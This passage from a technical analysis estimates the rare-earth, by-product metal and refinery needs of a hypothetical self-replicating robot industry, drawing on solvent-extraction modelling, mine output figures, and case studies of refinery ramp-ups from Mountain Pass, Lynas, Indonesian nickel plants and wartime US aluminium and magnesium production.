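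The copper figure is the most sensitive to geology. With 0.25% ore, electricity for copper would rise from 0.43 to 0.74 TWh, adding about a tenth to the total. If Koppelaar and Koppelaar's steep curve were right, 0.3% ore would need 255 GJ per tonne of copper before smelting. That is 12.8 PJ a year, or about 400 MW, which is more than all the electricity in the table.

The aluminium and silicon plants would need their 226 MW around the clock, because aluminium cells and crystal pullers cannot shut down at night and polysilicon rods take days to grow. Running the plants through fourteen hours without useful sun would take about 3 kWh of batteries per robot, more than the robot's own pack holds.

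## Producing rare earths and by-product metals

Magnets are the first material the loop runs short of, although the rare earths in them are not scarce. Some rare earths are more abundant in the Earth's crust than copper, according to *Functionalized Polymeric Nanoparticles for Yttrium Recovery by Chelating Effect*, but they seldom form rich deposits and nearly always occur mixed together. They are hard to separate because, in water, nearly all of them form ions with the same charge, +3, and almost the same size. The ions shrink by only about a sixth from lanthanum, the lightest of the series, to lutetium, the heaviest, or little more than 1% from one element to the next.

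### The separation factor

Refiners use solvent extraction. They stir a watery solution of rare-earth salts with an oily liquid that contains an extractant, a molecule that swaps hydrogen ions for metal ions. In simplified form, with RE for any rare earth and HA for the extractant:

RE³⁺ + 3HA → REA₃ + 3H⁺

The extractant and the metal it has picked up stay in the oil. The usual equipment is a mixer-settler, a stirred tank joined to a still one where the oil floats off the water. Heavier rare earths have smaller ions, which bind to the extractant slightly more strongly. A metal's distribution ratio, D, is its concentration in the oil divided by its concentration in the water after the exchange has finished. The separation factor compares two metals:

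β = D of the heavier metal ÷ D of the lighter metal

A separation factor of 1 means no separation. *Simulation of Solvent Extraction Circuits for the Separation of Rare Earth Elements* (Turgeon, Boulanger and Bazin, 2023) compares measurements from five studies. The average factor is 1.55 for praseodymium and cerium, neighbouring elements that a magnet producer has to separate. At that factor, if the water ends up holding equal amounts of the two, the mix of the two in the oil is 61% praseodymium.

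To get praseodymium 99.9% pure at one end of a row of mixer-settlers and cerium 99.9% pure at the other, the ratio between them has to change from 1:999 to 999:1. Each ideal stage multiplies the ratio by 1.55, so the minimum is

stages = ln(999 × 999) ÷ ln(1.55) = 31.5

That minimum applies to a row that recirculates everything and delivers no product. A working plant needs about twice as many stages. In the plant that Turgeon and colleagues simulated, the separation between cerium and praseodymium takes 30 stages for the oil to pick up metal, 40 for acid to wash the unwanted metal back out, and 4 to strip the product from the oil.

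The whole simulated plant has ten such rows, or banks, and 536 mixer-settlers. If it ran every day of the year, it would produce about 780 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide and 70 tonnes of dysprosium oxide, close to the scale of the illustrative case. A smaller plant would need the same number of tanks, though each would be smaller.

A loop that needed only NdPr could run with two of the banks, which have 115 mixer-settlers in all. Neodymium is easy to separate from the heavier rare earths because promethium, the next element, has no stable isotopes and is missing from the ore. The separation factor between neodymium and samarium, the element after promethium, averages 7.4, enough for an ideal separation in seven stages. The loop never has to separate neodymium from praseodymium, since magnet makers use them mixed.

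The factor for praseodymium and cerium varied widely across the five studies, from 1.09 to 2.03. By the same formula, those values require 161 and 20 ideal stages. The factor changes with the extractant, the acidity and the concentration of the solution, so engineers have to measure it on their own ore. Acidity can matter more than the number of stages. In one set of simulations, 20 stages with strong acid in the washing step gave praseodymium and neodymium at 99.9% purity, while 60 stages with weaker acid gave 47%. Turgeon and colleagues add that little public information exists about industrial separation, and that very few experts can help design a plant.

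### Why the plant takes weeks to settle

In a bank, the oil and water flow in opposite directions, and each metal ion moves back and forth between them. If the separation factor is 1.55 and the flows are set so that the two metals drift in opposite directions at equal rates, a praseodymium ion leaves a stage with the oil about 55% of the time and with the water 45%. It therefore needs about nine moves to advance one stage, and about 320 to cross half of a 70-stage bank. At 20 minutes per move, the crossing takes four or five days. The ends of the bank must settle to within one part in a thousand, which takes roughly three times as long, or two weeks.

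This rough estimate is consistent with a pilot circuit that the testing company SGS ran in Canada, which had still not reached a steady state after 21 days. In a full plant, each bank feeds the next, and a later bank cannot settle until its feed is constant. Dysprosium has to pass through four banks to become pure in the simulated plant, so its first steady output might come two months after start-up. A change in the ore or the acid restarts part of the wait.

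Operators can shorten the first wait by filling the tanks with material that is already close to the right composition at each stage. A loop would have to buy this material for its first plant but could take it from existing plants when building later ones.

### From ore to oxide

The two largest rare-earth mines outside China are Mountain Pass in California and Mount Weld in Western Australia. Mountain Pass has bastnäsite, a carbonate that contains fluorine, while the main rare-earth mineral at Mount Weld is monazite, a phosphate. Both mines grind the ore and float it with air bubbles, much as a copper mill does. They lose more of the metal than a copper mill because the worthless minerals react to the flotation chemicals in much the same way as the rare-earth minerals.

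Monazite does not dissolve readily, so refiners have to break it up chemically, a step they call cracking. They either bake it with concentrated sulphuric acid at several hundred degrees or cook it in hot caustic soda:

2REPO₄ + 3H₂SO₄ → RE₂(SO₄)₃ + 2H₃PO₄

REPO₄ + 3NaOH → RE(OH)₃ + Na₃PO₄

Bastnäsite is easier to process. Roasting drives off its carbon dioxide, and hydrochloric acid then dissolves most of the rare earths. Roasting in air also oxidizes cerium from +3 to +4, a state in which it barely dissolves. Cerium makes up about half of the rare earths in the ore, so leaving it behind roughly halves the load on the extraction plant and makes it easier to separate praseodymium from the lighter rare earths.

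Monazite usually contains thorium, sometimes several per cent, and a little uranium. Thorium ions have a charge of +4 and form a solid hydroxide when the refiner makes the solution slightly less acidic. Iron also comes out at this step, while the rare earths stay dissolved. Removing the uranium takes a separate ion-exchange or extraction step. Someone then has to store the radioactive residue permanently.

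Impurities from the mine can disrupt all these steps. In the quarter to June 2026, a change in the ore and a new crusher at Mount Weld let more impurities into the concentrate, and the cracking and leaching plants in Australia and Malaysia became less productive, according to Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

The largest flows in solvent extraction are acid and alkali. In the simulation, the two banks needed for NdPr use about 10.5 tonnes of 30% hydrochloric acid and 2.4 tonnes of 50% caustic soda per tonne of mixed rare-earth oxide. The simulated feed was unusually rich in heavy rare earths, so an ordinary ore may need less. All ten banks together use 44 tonnes of acid and 17 tonnes of caustic soda, though these totals may be too high if each bank's figure is per tonne of that bank's own feed.

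Most of this ends up as salty waste water. According to an often-quoted estimate from the Chinese Society of Rare Earths, plants that bake concentrate in sulphuric acid produce 75 cubic metres of acidic water and about a tonne of radioactive residue per tonne of rare-earth oxide.

A closed-loop plant could make its own hydrochloric acid and caustic soda by passing a current through brine, which yields chlorine, hydrogen and caustic soda. Burning the chlorine with the hydrogen gives hydrogen chloride for the acid. In the illustrative case, the two banks would use about 20,000 tonnes of chlorine a year, which would take around 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity to make. Neutralising the used acid with the used alkali would give about 33,000 tonnes of salt a year, which the plant could clean and reuse.

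Sulphuric acid can be harder to get. About half the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and the strait's closure led China to curb exports of the acid in May 2026, according to the IEA. For some minerals, producers then spent more on acid than on energy. Cracking the loop's concentrate might take 20,000 tonnes of acid a year. A copper smelter making 50,000 tonnes of metal gives off enough sulphur to make about 150,000 tonnes of acid. But if the loop leached its copper from oxide ore, which is quicker for a small group, it would use up acid instead.

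### From oxide to magnet

Hydrogen and carbon cannot practically turn neodymium oxide into clean metal, because neodymium holds its oxygen too tightly and readily forms carbides. Refiners dissolve the oxide in molten fluoride salts at about 1,050°C and pass a current through it from carbon anodes, much as in aluminium smelting:

Nd₂O₃ + 3C → 2Nd + 3CO

kWh per kg = 0.56 × voltage ÷ current efficiency

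At 10 volts and 75% efficiency, the cell uses 7.5 kWh per kilogram of metal, about half as much as aluminium smelting. The cells are small, and one running at 6,000 amperes makes about 70 tonnes a year, so the illustrative case would need about thirteen.

Magnet makers melt the metal with iron and boron in a vacuum furnace and pour the alloy onto a spinning, water-cooled copper wheel, which freezes it into thin flakes. Hydrogen cracks the flakes, and jets of nitrogen grind them to a powder with grains 3 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre across, so fine that it would catch fire in air. Each grain is roughly a single crystal of Nd₂Fe₁₄B, which has one preferred direction of magnetisation. A press squeezes the powder in a strong magnetic field that lines up the grains. Sintering for a few hours in vacuum at around 1,050°C fuses the grains into a solid block without fully melting them. The makers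 then heat-treat the blocks, cut them, coat them against rust, and magnetise them with a pulse of magnetic field.

All of this equipment runs on electricity and might use 10 to 20 megawatt-hours per tonne of magnets. At the middle of that range, the powder and furnace work for 3,000 tonnes of magnets would use about 45 GWh a year. The metal adds 7 GWh and the brine 50 GWh, for a total of roughly 100 GWh. That would add about 4% to the electricity the loop uses for steel, aluminium, copper and silicon, so energy does not limit magnet production.

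### Dysprosium and terbium

The field from a motor's windings opposes its magnets, and a magnet's resistance to such a field, called coercivity, falls quickly as it warms. Ordinary neodymium magnets are reliable up to about 80°C. Replacing some of the neodymium with a few per cent of dysprosium can raise that limit to 150°C or more, because dysprosium atoms hold the magnetization more firmly along the crystal's preferred direction. Terbium has a stronger effect but is scarcer. Both metals weaken the magnet somewhat because their own magnetism opposes that of the iron.

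Grain boundary diffusion is a cheaper method that needs much less of either metal. The maker coats a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heats it, so the metal spreads along the boundaries between the grains, where the magnetisation starts to reverse. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), patents cover much of this technique, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese cost. A state could ignore the patents, but it would still have to develop the equipment.

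At the assumed 2% of their mass, the loop's magnets would need 60 tonnes of dysprosium a year, or 69 tonnes of oxide. Lynas Rare Earths, the Australian company that owns Mount Weld, produced 62 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium combined in the year to June 2026. The loop would need more than that in dysprosium alone, but only a seventh of the company's NdPr. Lynas made its first dysprosium only in mid-2025, so its output should rise, but its ore contains little of the metal.

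Ion-adsorption clays contain a much larger share. They form where warm rain has weathered granite and left rare-earth ions attached to the clay, mostly in southern China and Myanmar. The clay may hold only 0.1% rare earths, but miners do not have to grind or crack it. They wash the ions off with ammonium sulphate solution, which leaves most of the thorium behind. If dysprosium were 4% of the rare earths in the clay and 70% of it were recovered, the loop would need to treat 2.5 million tonnes of clay a year. Miners often pump the solution straight into the hillside, which avoids digging but pollutes groundwater and can cause landslides.

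MP Materials (2025), which owns Mountain Pass, plans to make more than 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year in California from 3,000 tonnes of feedstock. The company expects this to be enough for 10,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets, which implies the same 2% dysprosium and terbium content. The plant could also take material from other suppliers, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025).

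### The ore behind 3,000 tonnes of magnets

The 3,000 tonnes of magnets in the illustrative case take 1,050 tonnes of NdPr oxide, if the loop recycles its own cuttings. The ore needed is

ore = oxide ÷ (grade × NdPr share × recovery)

This estimate assumes that the ore is 6% rare-earth oxide, roughly the grade at both mines, that NdPr is 16% of the rare earths, as at Mountain Pass, and that milling and refining together recover 60%. The loop then needs about 180,000 tonnes of ore a year, or 500 tonnes a day. With an NdPr share of 24%, closer to Mount Weld's, it needs about 120,000 tonnes a year. Either figure is less than 2% of the 11.4 million tonnes of ore needed for the copper.

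The table compares the loop's 1,050 tonnes with recent output. The figures come from Lynas Rare Earths' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) and from MP Materials' results for 2025 (MP Materials (2026)) and for July to September 2026 (MP Materials (2026)).

| Mine and period | NdPr output, tonnes a year | Loop's share | Robots a year at full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Weld, year to June 2026 | 7,260 | 14% | 6.9 million |
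| Mountain Pass, 2025 | 2,599 | 40% | 2.5 million |
| Mountain Pass, July to September 2026, as a yearly rate | 4,072 | 26% | 3.9 million |

At their latest production rates, the two mines together could supply enough metal for nearly eleven million robots a year. A self-replicating robot industry that started at one million robots a year and doubled its output every year would need more than that in about three and a half years, even if nobody else bought any of the metal.

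At Mountain Pass, the refinery limits output more than the mine does. The concentrate produced from July to September contained 12,887 tonnes of rare-earth oxide, including about 2,060 tonnes of NdPr, assuming a 16% share. The company produced 1,018 tonnes of separated NdPr, about half that amount. The rest must have gone into stock, stayed in the plant or been lost in processing. A group that opened a second Mountain Pass would have plenty of concentrate long before it had enough separated oxide.

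The loop would have little use for most of the rare earths it separates. In the plant that Turgeon and colleagues simulated, lanthanum and cerium make up 58% of the output by mass but bring in under 2% of the revenue at 2021 prices. The illustrative case would leave about 5,500 tonnes a year of rare earths other than NdPr. Nearly all of this would be lanthanum and cerium, and the loop could store it.

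### Alternatives to solvent extraction

According to *Recent Advances in Rare Earth Element Recovery* (Lake, Siegrist and colleagues, 2025), multistep solvent extraction was still the most common industrial method for separating rare earths in October 2025. A better method would need a higher separation factor. The ideal separation that takes 32 stages at a factor of 1.55 would take six at a factor of 10 and three at a factor of 100. With fewer stages, a plant would also reach steady state in days.

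Proteins have drawn the most interest. In 2018 chemists isolated lanmodulin, a protein that binds rare earths strongly, from a bacterium that uses these metals. Several groups have since made short fragments of it, which are easier to produce than the whole protein. *Influence of Head‐to‐Tail Cyclization of Lanmodulin‐Inspired Peptides on Lanthanide Affinity and Structure* tests whether joining the ends of such a fragment into a ring changes how strongly it binds. *X-ray absorption spectroscopy of lanmodulin-derived peptides bound to rare earth elements* examines how the fragments hold the metal. Another group works with part of a toxin from the whooping-cough bacterium that condenses when it binds rare earths (*Rare Earth Element-Induced Condensation of the Block V of the Repeats-in-Toxin Domain*). All of these are laboratory studies of molecules, far from use in a refinery.

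A lanmodulin molecule weighs about 12,000 atomic units and binds three rare-earth ions tightly, so a kilogram of the protein holds about 35 grams of metal. The illustrative case separates 15 tonnes of rare earths a day. At one cycle of binding and release every hour, the plant would need 18 tonnes of the protein, which would have to survive thousands of cycles in acid. Separating only the dysprosium might take under 200 kg, so a loop would have more reason to try proteins on the heavy rare earths first.

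Other methods target easier separations. *Macrocyclic Chelators for Aqueous Lanthanide Separations via Precipitation* describes ring-shaped molecules that are meant to separate the rare earths in old magnets by making some of them settle out of water, without oil. Neodymium and dysprosium are six places apart in the series, so they differ far more than neighbours do. *Separation of Light and Heavy Rare Earth Elements* uses a mat of fine fibres soaked in extractant to separate the light elements from the heavy ones. Lake and colleagues review magnetic fields, another possibility because rare-earth ions differ much more in magnetism than in size. However, the magnetic pull on a dissolved ion is very weak, and random motion in the water tends to undo the separation.

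*On membrane-based approaches for rare earths separation and extraction* (2024) is too optimistic in arguing that membranes could replace solvent extraction immediately. Its reason is that present plants use large amounts of energy and organic chemicals and leave a lot of acidic or alkaline waste water, but its own example of a cleaner process is a variant of solvent extraction that replaces most of the water with ethylene glycol. That process raised the purity of a dysprosium group from 54% to 98.7% in 16 laboratory mixer-settlers, and according to the review, such examples still need testing at larger scale.

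Chromatography, which passes the solution through a column of resin beads, is closest to industrial use. Chemists used it to make the first large amounts of pure rare earths in the 1940s and 1950s. Industry then switched to solvent extraction because it could run continuously with more concentrated solutions. ReElement Technologies, an Indiana company, has revived chromatography, and in November 2025 the US government agreed to lend the company $80 million to expand. A group that needed to build quickly would still do best to copy a working solvent-extraction plant, perhaps with centrifuges instead of settling tanks. Nuclear-fuel reprocessors already use centrifuges to separate oil from water in seconds, and doing the same here would shorten the 20-minute moves assumed in the two-week estimate.

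### Metals that come from other metals' refineries

A by-product metal is one that companies obtain mainly while producing another metal. Bauxite contains roughly 50 grams of gallium per tonne, and about 70% of that dissolves along with the aluminium in the hot caustic soda of the Bayer process. Because the refinery reuses this solution, gallium builds up in it until a resin can extract it.

Making a tonne of alumina takes 2.5 tonnes of bauxite and dissolves about 88 grams of gallium. A refinery that recovers 50 grams of this, somewhat more than half, must make 20,000 tonnes of alumina from 50,000 tonnes of bauxite to produce a tonne of gallium. World gallium output is only about 6 grams per tonne of alumina because most refineries have no recovery plant.

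At the assumed 6 grams per robot, the loop needs 6 tonnes of gallium a year. Refining its own 154,000 tonnes of alumina would yield 7.7 tonnes, which is barely enough. With poor bauxite, at 30 grams per tonne of alumina, it would yield only 4.6 tonnes. Growth does not change this, since the loop's alumina output and gallium needs double together. But a small group that bought its alumina, the quickest route to aluminium, would produce no gallium. To make 6 tonnes a year, it would have to build a refinery for 120,000 tonnes of alumina a year.

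Magnets can use ordinary refined gallium, but chips need it extremely pure. According to the IEA, refining gallium to that purity depends on one or two specialised equipment suppliers.

Indium and germanium are largely by-products of zinc refining. Zinc ore contains traces of both, which collect in the refineries' dusts and residues. Some germanium also comes from coal ash. Indium goes into display coatings and some solders, and germanium into infrared lenses and optical fibre. The illustrative case omits zinc, although steel frames that stand outdoors for decades usually have a zinc coating. If the coating weighed 4% as much as the 250 kg of steel under each robot's solar panels, each robot would need 10 kg of zinc. A refinery producing 10,000 tonnes of zinc a year, enough for a million robots, might then yield half a tonne of indium, or half a gram per robot.

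Most cobalt comes from copper mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo and nickel mines in Indonesia. A loop with iron-phosphate batteries would need cobalt mainly to bind the tungsten carbide in cutting tools, perhaps 10 grams per robot. A copper mine in Chile would supply almost none, so whether the loop had to buy cobalt would depend on which copper deposit it mined.

Owners rarely build a smelter for its by-products, so high prices for a minor metal do little to increase supply. The IEA reports that the benchmark fee for processing copper concentrate fell to zero in 2026, which leaves smelters more dependent on by-product sales. If smelters close, the supply of minor metals falls too.

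The loop could also run short of silver, which its solar panels need. About a quarter of the world's mined silver comes from copper mines, which yield an average of some 280 grams per tonne of copper. At that rate, the loop's 50,000 tonnes of copper would yield 14 tonnes of silver, but it is assumed to need 50. If the loop leached its copper, nearly all the silver would stay in the heaps, because dilute sulphuric acid dissolves very little of it. The loop would have to buy silver, open a silver or lead mine, or make solar cells with copper contacts, which are harder to produce because copper damages silicon if it spreads into the cell.

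## Building a refinery and making it work

The time needed to bring a refinery to full production has three parts: design and equipment ordering, construction, and ramp-up, which lasts until the plant reaches its design output and purity. Published lead times usually end at first output, so they leave out ramp-up. Many refineries lose more time during ramp-up than in either of the other stages, and some never complete it.

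### Design, orders and construction

An engineering firm takes roughly a year to design a copy of a plant it has built before. A new process, or a familiar one on unfamiliar ore, needs a pilot plant first, which can add a year or two. Aluminium smelters and electrolysis plants also need large transformers and rectifiers. Only a few makers build these, to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. A group in a hurry can order them early, but it risks buying the wrong size.

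A copper smelter at Manyar in Indonesia took about six and a half years to go from agreement to first refined copper. The American company Freeport-McMoRan agreed in December 2018 to build it within five years. Construction began in October 2021, after almost three years of design, negotiation and pandemic delay, and finished in mid-2024. That October a fire in the section that cleans the furnace gas closed the plant, and it didn't make its first refined copper until mid-2025.

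The table gives rounded times for other plants. The dates are mostly the companies' own.

| Plant | Construction to first output | First output to design output |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, Daqo, Xinjiang (2021) | 9 months | about 1 month |
| Polysilicon, Wacker, Tennessee (2016) | nearly 5 years | under 1 year |
| Aluminium, EMAL, Abu Dhabi (2009) | 2 years | 1 year |
| Iron by direct reduction, Cleveland-Cliffs, Ohio (2020) | 2.5 years | under 1 year |
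| Nickel, Huayue, Indonesia (2021) | under 2 years | under 1 year |
| Rare earths, Molycorp, California (2013) | 2 years | never |
| Rare earths, MP Materials, California (2023) | about 2 years | not yet, after 3 years |

Some of the gap in construction time between the two polysilicon plants comes from business circumstances rather than engineering. Wacker, a German company, deliberately slowed work on its American plant after the price of polysilicon collapsed, while Daqo was extending a site where it already had trained operators, steam and power. Hemlock, an American producer, spent about $1.2 billion on a Tennessee plant and abandoned it in 2014 without ever opening it. A self-replicating industry would not stop building because silicon had become cheap, so the American construction times overstate how long it would need. Daqo's nine months understate it, since a newcomer would have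 no site to extend.

The IEA estimates that refining projects outside today's leading producing countries cost 20% to more than 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Much of the extra cost comes from having no industrial base nearby to supply pumps, linings and repairs, which also slows construction. For rare-earth processing and battery-grade graphite, only a handful of firms outside China supply the key equipment, often with long waits (IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026)).

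In October 2025 Lynas Rare Earths estimated that a larger plant for separating heavy rare earths in Malaysia would cost about A$180 million. By July 2026 the estimate had risen to A$294 million, which the company attributed to extra equipment for customers' purity requirements, the price of buying outside China, and general cost increases. It expects the first new product, gadolinium, in the second half of 2027, then yttrium in early 2028 and lutetium later. Lynas has separated rare earths for more than a decade and is building on its own site, yet it is allowing nearly two years to produce the first new oxide and longer for the rest.

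### McNulty's four classes

In 1998 the American metallurgist Terry McNulty plotted the output of 41 new metallurgical and chemical plants against time since start-up and drew four average curves through the data. On his graph, the best plants, Series 1, reach about four-fifths of design output within a year, while the worst, Series 4, are still at around half or less after three years. The characteristics of each series described below come from *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025) by Hatch, an engineering company that works with McNulty.

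| Class | What the plants had in common |
|---|---|
| Series 1 | Process already proven elsewhere, full pilot tests, trained workers, experienced supervisors, technical help during start-up |
| Series 2 | At least one of: an early licence for the process; prototype equipment; incomplete pilot tests or unrepresentative samples; extreme heat, pressure or corrosion; careless design of simple steps such as moving solids |
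| Series 3 | Series 2 problems and some of: very little pilot testing, poorly understood feed, neglect of product quality, serious design flaws, fast-tracked engineering and construction |
| Series 4 | Series 2 and 3 problems, with undersized equipment, prototypes in two or more critical steps, or chemistry that nobody understood |

Most of these marks are visible before start-up, so the list can serve as a warning. Trouble is likely if a company has tested its process on only one part of the deposit or has shrunk its tanks to save money. In *Plant Ramp-Up Profiles an Update with Emphasis on Process Development*, McNulty (2014) says the classes reflect how much care the owners took while developing the project.

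The set has since grown to about 140 plants. MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty report in *Mcnulty Curves* that the causes of success and failure have stayed the same. About half the plants performed like Series 1, and the other half did not reach design output within a reasonable time. Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026) reports that a quarter of ramp-ups fail. Both figures can be right if some of the slow plants eventually recovered.

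This evidence calls for some caution because McNulty and his co-authors are consultants who sell the kind of careful work they recommend, and they studied only plants whose records they could get. They also looked for causes after they knew the outcome. Anyone explaining a failed plant will notice that its pilot tests were limited, but may not check whether some successful plants had limited tests too. The classes are more useful as a list of risks than as a forecast for a particular plant.

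Fast-tracking a refinery's construction can leave a group in a hurry with less total output within a few years if it makes the ramp-up much slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plant takes three years to build and then climbs steadily to full output in one year, while a fast-tracked plant takes two years to build and then climbs steadily to full output in five. The plant that took longer to build overtakes the fast-tracked one in total output about three years and ten months after the start. After five years, it has produced the equivalent of 1.5 years at full output, compared with 0.9 for the fast-tracked plant.

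Fast construction doesn't always slow the ramp-up. The Bald Hill lithium plant in Western Australia went from a measured resource to full production on a fast-track schedule, and it ramped up faster than the quickest of McNulty's curves. But Bald Hill made a concentrate by crushing and sorting rock, which is a much more forgiving process than separating neighbouring rare earths.

### Nickel plants in Australia and Indonesia

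The illustrative case uses no nickel, but nickel refineries provide the best available evidence on what makes a ramp-up quick, because companies have tried the same process many times with very different results. The process, high-pressure acid leaching (HPAL), heats low-grade nickel ore with sulphuric acid to around 250°C in a large pressure vessel called an autoclave. The acid attacks pipes and valves, and solids build up on the vessel walls.

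The first commercial plant to use high-pressure acid leaching (HPAL) opened at Moa Bay in Cuba in the late 1950s, and the patent has long been open to anyone, according to Valle in *Keys to a Successful Nickel Laterite HPAL Design and Operations*. Even so, three plants opened in Australia in the late 1990s, and two of them, Cawse and Bulong, closed. The third, Murrin Murrin, has run consistently only since 2012 (Wood Mackenzie). At Goro in New Caledonia, the budget rose from $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion, ramp-up took two years longer than planned, and the plant hardly ever reached its design output, according to S&P Global.

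Then Chinese companies built HPAL plants in Indonesia that reached design output in about twelve months, compared with an average of five years or more for western plants. Wood Mackenzie's *The rise and rise of Indonesian HPAL* puts the cost of the Indonesian plants at $30,000 to $35,000 per tonne of yearly nickel capacity, about a third of what the western plants cost.

Wood Mackenzie mainly credits Ramu, a Chinese-built plant in Papua New Guinea, for the fast Indonesian ramp-ups. Ramu took six years to reach its design output, about as long as the western plants took. Once it worked, the engineering firm that designed it used a very similar process, with the same arrangement of heating and pressure-release stages, at Obi Island in Indonesia. The fast Indonesian ramp-ups therefore followed a slow one that others had paid for. Ramu still runs well and made 33,007 tonnes of nickel in 2025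 (SMM's *Nickel 28 Reports Ramu MHP Output of 33,007t Ni in FY2025*).

The plants in the comparison also differ in their sites. Two of the three early Indonesian plants stand in an industrial park that has run nickel furnaces since 2015 and already had a port, power, workers and ore supply. The Obi plant was also added to an existing nickel site. Wood Mackenzie doesn't try to separate the effect of the park from that of the design. A small group on an empty site would lack the park's advantages, and it would lack the design's too unless it could hire engineers who had run such a plant.

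Later projects have been quick too. The Australian company Nickel Industries decided in October 2023 to build the Excelsior plant in Indonesia, with a capacity of 72,000 tonnes a year, and planned to start production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Argus Media. In September 2025 it still expected to begin start-up tests in the last quarter (S&P Global's *Nickel Industries to add battery products, grow ore throughput fivefold by 2026-27* (2025)). Project Blue's *PT KNI delivers first autoclave at Indonesian HPAL project* (2025) reports that work at Pomalaa began in September 2025, with the first autoclave in place by mid-December and operation due in early 2026. Six months is too short to build a whole plant of that size, so installation presumably began in September on a site that crews had already prepared.

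Much of what moved from Ramu to Obi is knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how scale forms on a valve and which readings drift before a leak. Hatch argues that the industry is losing this practical judgement as experienced engineers and operators retire and fewer students take up mineral engineering. The knowledge is also specific to the equipment. Nyrstar's smelter at Port Pirie in South Australia has operated since 1889, but it still had many problems to solve when it replaced its old sintering plant with a new kind of furnace (*Nyrstar Port Pirie Transformation, Commissioning and Ramp-Up*, 2019). Start-up also needs about three times as many operators and maintenance workers as normal running, and owners often realise this too late.

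### Mountain Pass and Kalgoorlie

Molycorp, an American company, tried to make the Mountain Pass mine in California a major rare-earth producer again. It began building a new processing complex in January 2011 and started up the first phase in January 2013, according to Mining Technology. Construction was quick, but production fell behind schedule. Molycorp had planned to reach 19,050 tonnes of rare-earth oxide a year by the end of 2012 and 40,000 tonnes by mid-2013. By January 2013 the first target had moved to mid-2013, and the second phase was also in trouble (Ausick 2013, *Molycorp Has Some Problems*).

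Molycorp never reached its first-phase production target at Mountain Pass. In 2014 the site produced about 5,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter of that target. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in June 2015 and announced in August that it would close the mine, according to High Country News' *Why rare earth mining in the West is a bust*. The project had cost $1.25 billion by one count and $1.7 billion according to MP Materials, the present owner.

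The warning signs match McNulty's list. *The collapse of American rare earth mining and lessons learned* (Green, 2019) says investors had backed new but untested technologies. During the ramp-up, Molycorp told the US Senate that the site had twelve operating systems that had to work together, some in sequence and some in parallel, and that it was still optimising the chemistry. If twelve systems ran in sequence, each was available 95% of the time, and any failure stopped the rest, the plant would run only 54% of the time. Storage between the steps reduces this loss, but new plants often have too little of it.

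Rare-earth prices also fell steeply after 2011, and Molycorp was deep in debt. A plant running at a quarter of its target output might have survived at 2011 prices, so Molycorp's bankruptcy is weak evidence that its plant could never have worked. The missed output target is good evidence that the plant was not yet working two years after start-up.

MP Materials took over in 2017 and went more slowly. It sold concentrate to China for several years and restored the roasting step that Molycorp had left out, which removes most of the cerium. It made its first separated NdPr in the second half of 2023. Three years later it was running at two-thirds of its design output of about 6,075 tonnes a year, better than Molycorp but well behind the Indonesian nickel plants.

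Lynas has more experience refining rare earths than anyone else outside China, and its ramp-up has still been slow. Its Malaysian refinery delivered its first products in 2013, but the company did not make a yearly profit until 2018. In November 2024 it opened a second plant, at Kalgoorlie in Western Australia, to crack and leach concentrate from Mount Weld. In the June quarter of 2026 it was still clearing bottlenecks there and had just started precipitating the rare earths continuously, which should allow that step to reach its design rate. Some of the trouble came from the simple steps on McNulty's list, such as the change of crusher and the new water recycling plant at Mount Weld.

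Electricity was the other problem. A single transmission line connects Kalgoorlie to the main grid, and after power cuts in November 2025 Lynas expected to lose about a month's production that quarter (*Lynas warns of production hit from power disruptions at Kalgoorlie*). NdPr output fell from 2,003 tonnes to 1,404, though planned maintenance in Malaysia contributed. In July 2026 the interim chief executive said there was still about one power failure a month, and the company was considering leaving the grid, according to RenewEconomy's *Rinehart-back miner achieves 90 pct renewables in June quarter*. In the following quarter Kalgoorlie stopped for two weeks during grid repairs, but Lynas still produced 2,082 tonnes of NdPr (International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026)). Over a full year, that rate would yield about 80% of its target of 10,500 tonnes.

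A self-replicating industry with its own solar plant and batteries would avoid Kalgoorlie's grid, but its power system would also be new and have its own ramp-up.

### Wartime magnesium and aluminium

During the Second World War, the United States raised its yearly output of new aluminium from about 150,000 tonnes in 1939 to about 835,000 in 1943, and its output of magnesium from about 3,000 tonnes to 167,000. Over those four years, aluminium output doubled every 19 months on average, and magnesium output every eight months. This is the strongest evidence that refining can grow as fast as a self-replicating robot industry would need, at least from a small base.

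Individual plants were built just as quickly. Reynolds, which made aluminium foil and had never smelted the metal, broke ground at Listerhill, Alabama, in November 1940 and produced its first aluminium in May 1941. Dow Chemical, which had been making magnesium from brine since 1916, built a plant in Texas to extract it from sea water in less than a year. Basic Magnesium, in Nevada, started construction in September 1941, made its first ingot in August 1942 and was at full output by mid-1943.

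Basic Magnesium had no experience making magnesium, but it used the process of a British company, Magnesium Elektron, which sent engineers to the plant in Nevada. Power came from the Hoover Dam, which was a few miles away and only six years old. About 13,000 people worked on construction at the peak. The government paid for the plant, bought the metal and gave the plant's orders for steel and machinery priority over civilian ones. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent silver to make the heavy conductors for some of the wartime plants.

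Despite state direction, Henry Kaiser's magnesium plant at Permanente, California, ran far below its design output for its first two years or so because its process was not ready. The plant reduced magnesium oxide with carbon, which nobody had done on that scale. The metal came out as a fine dust that caught fire easily, and some workers died.

The wartime successes also relied on steps that are easy to copy. Aluminium and magnesium are both made in rows of identical electrolysis cells, so builders can repeat one design and operators can train on cells already running. A large state running a robot loop could recreate most of these conditions. A small private group could buy the process and perhaps replace the 13,000 builders with robots, but it could not get priority from every supplier or borrow the Treasury's silver, and it would need an existing large power source.

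### The acid shortage of 2026

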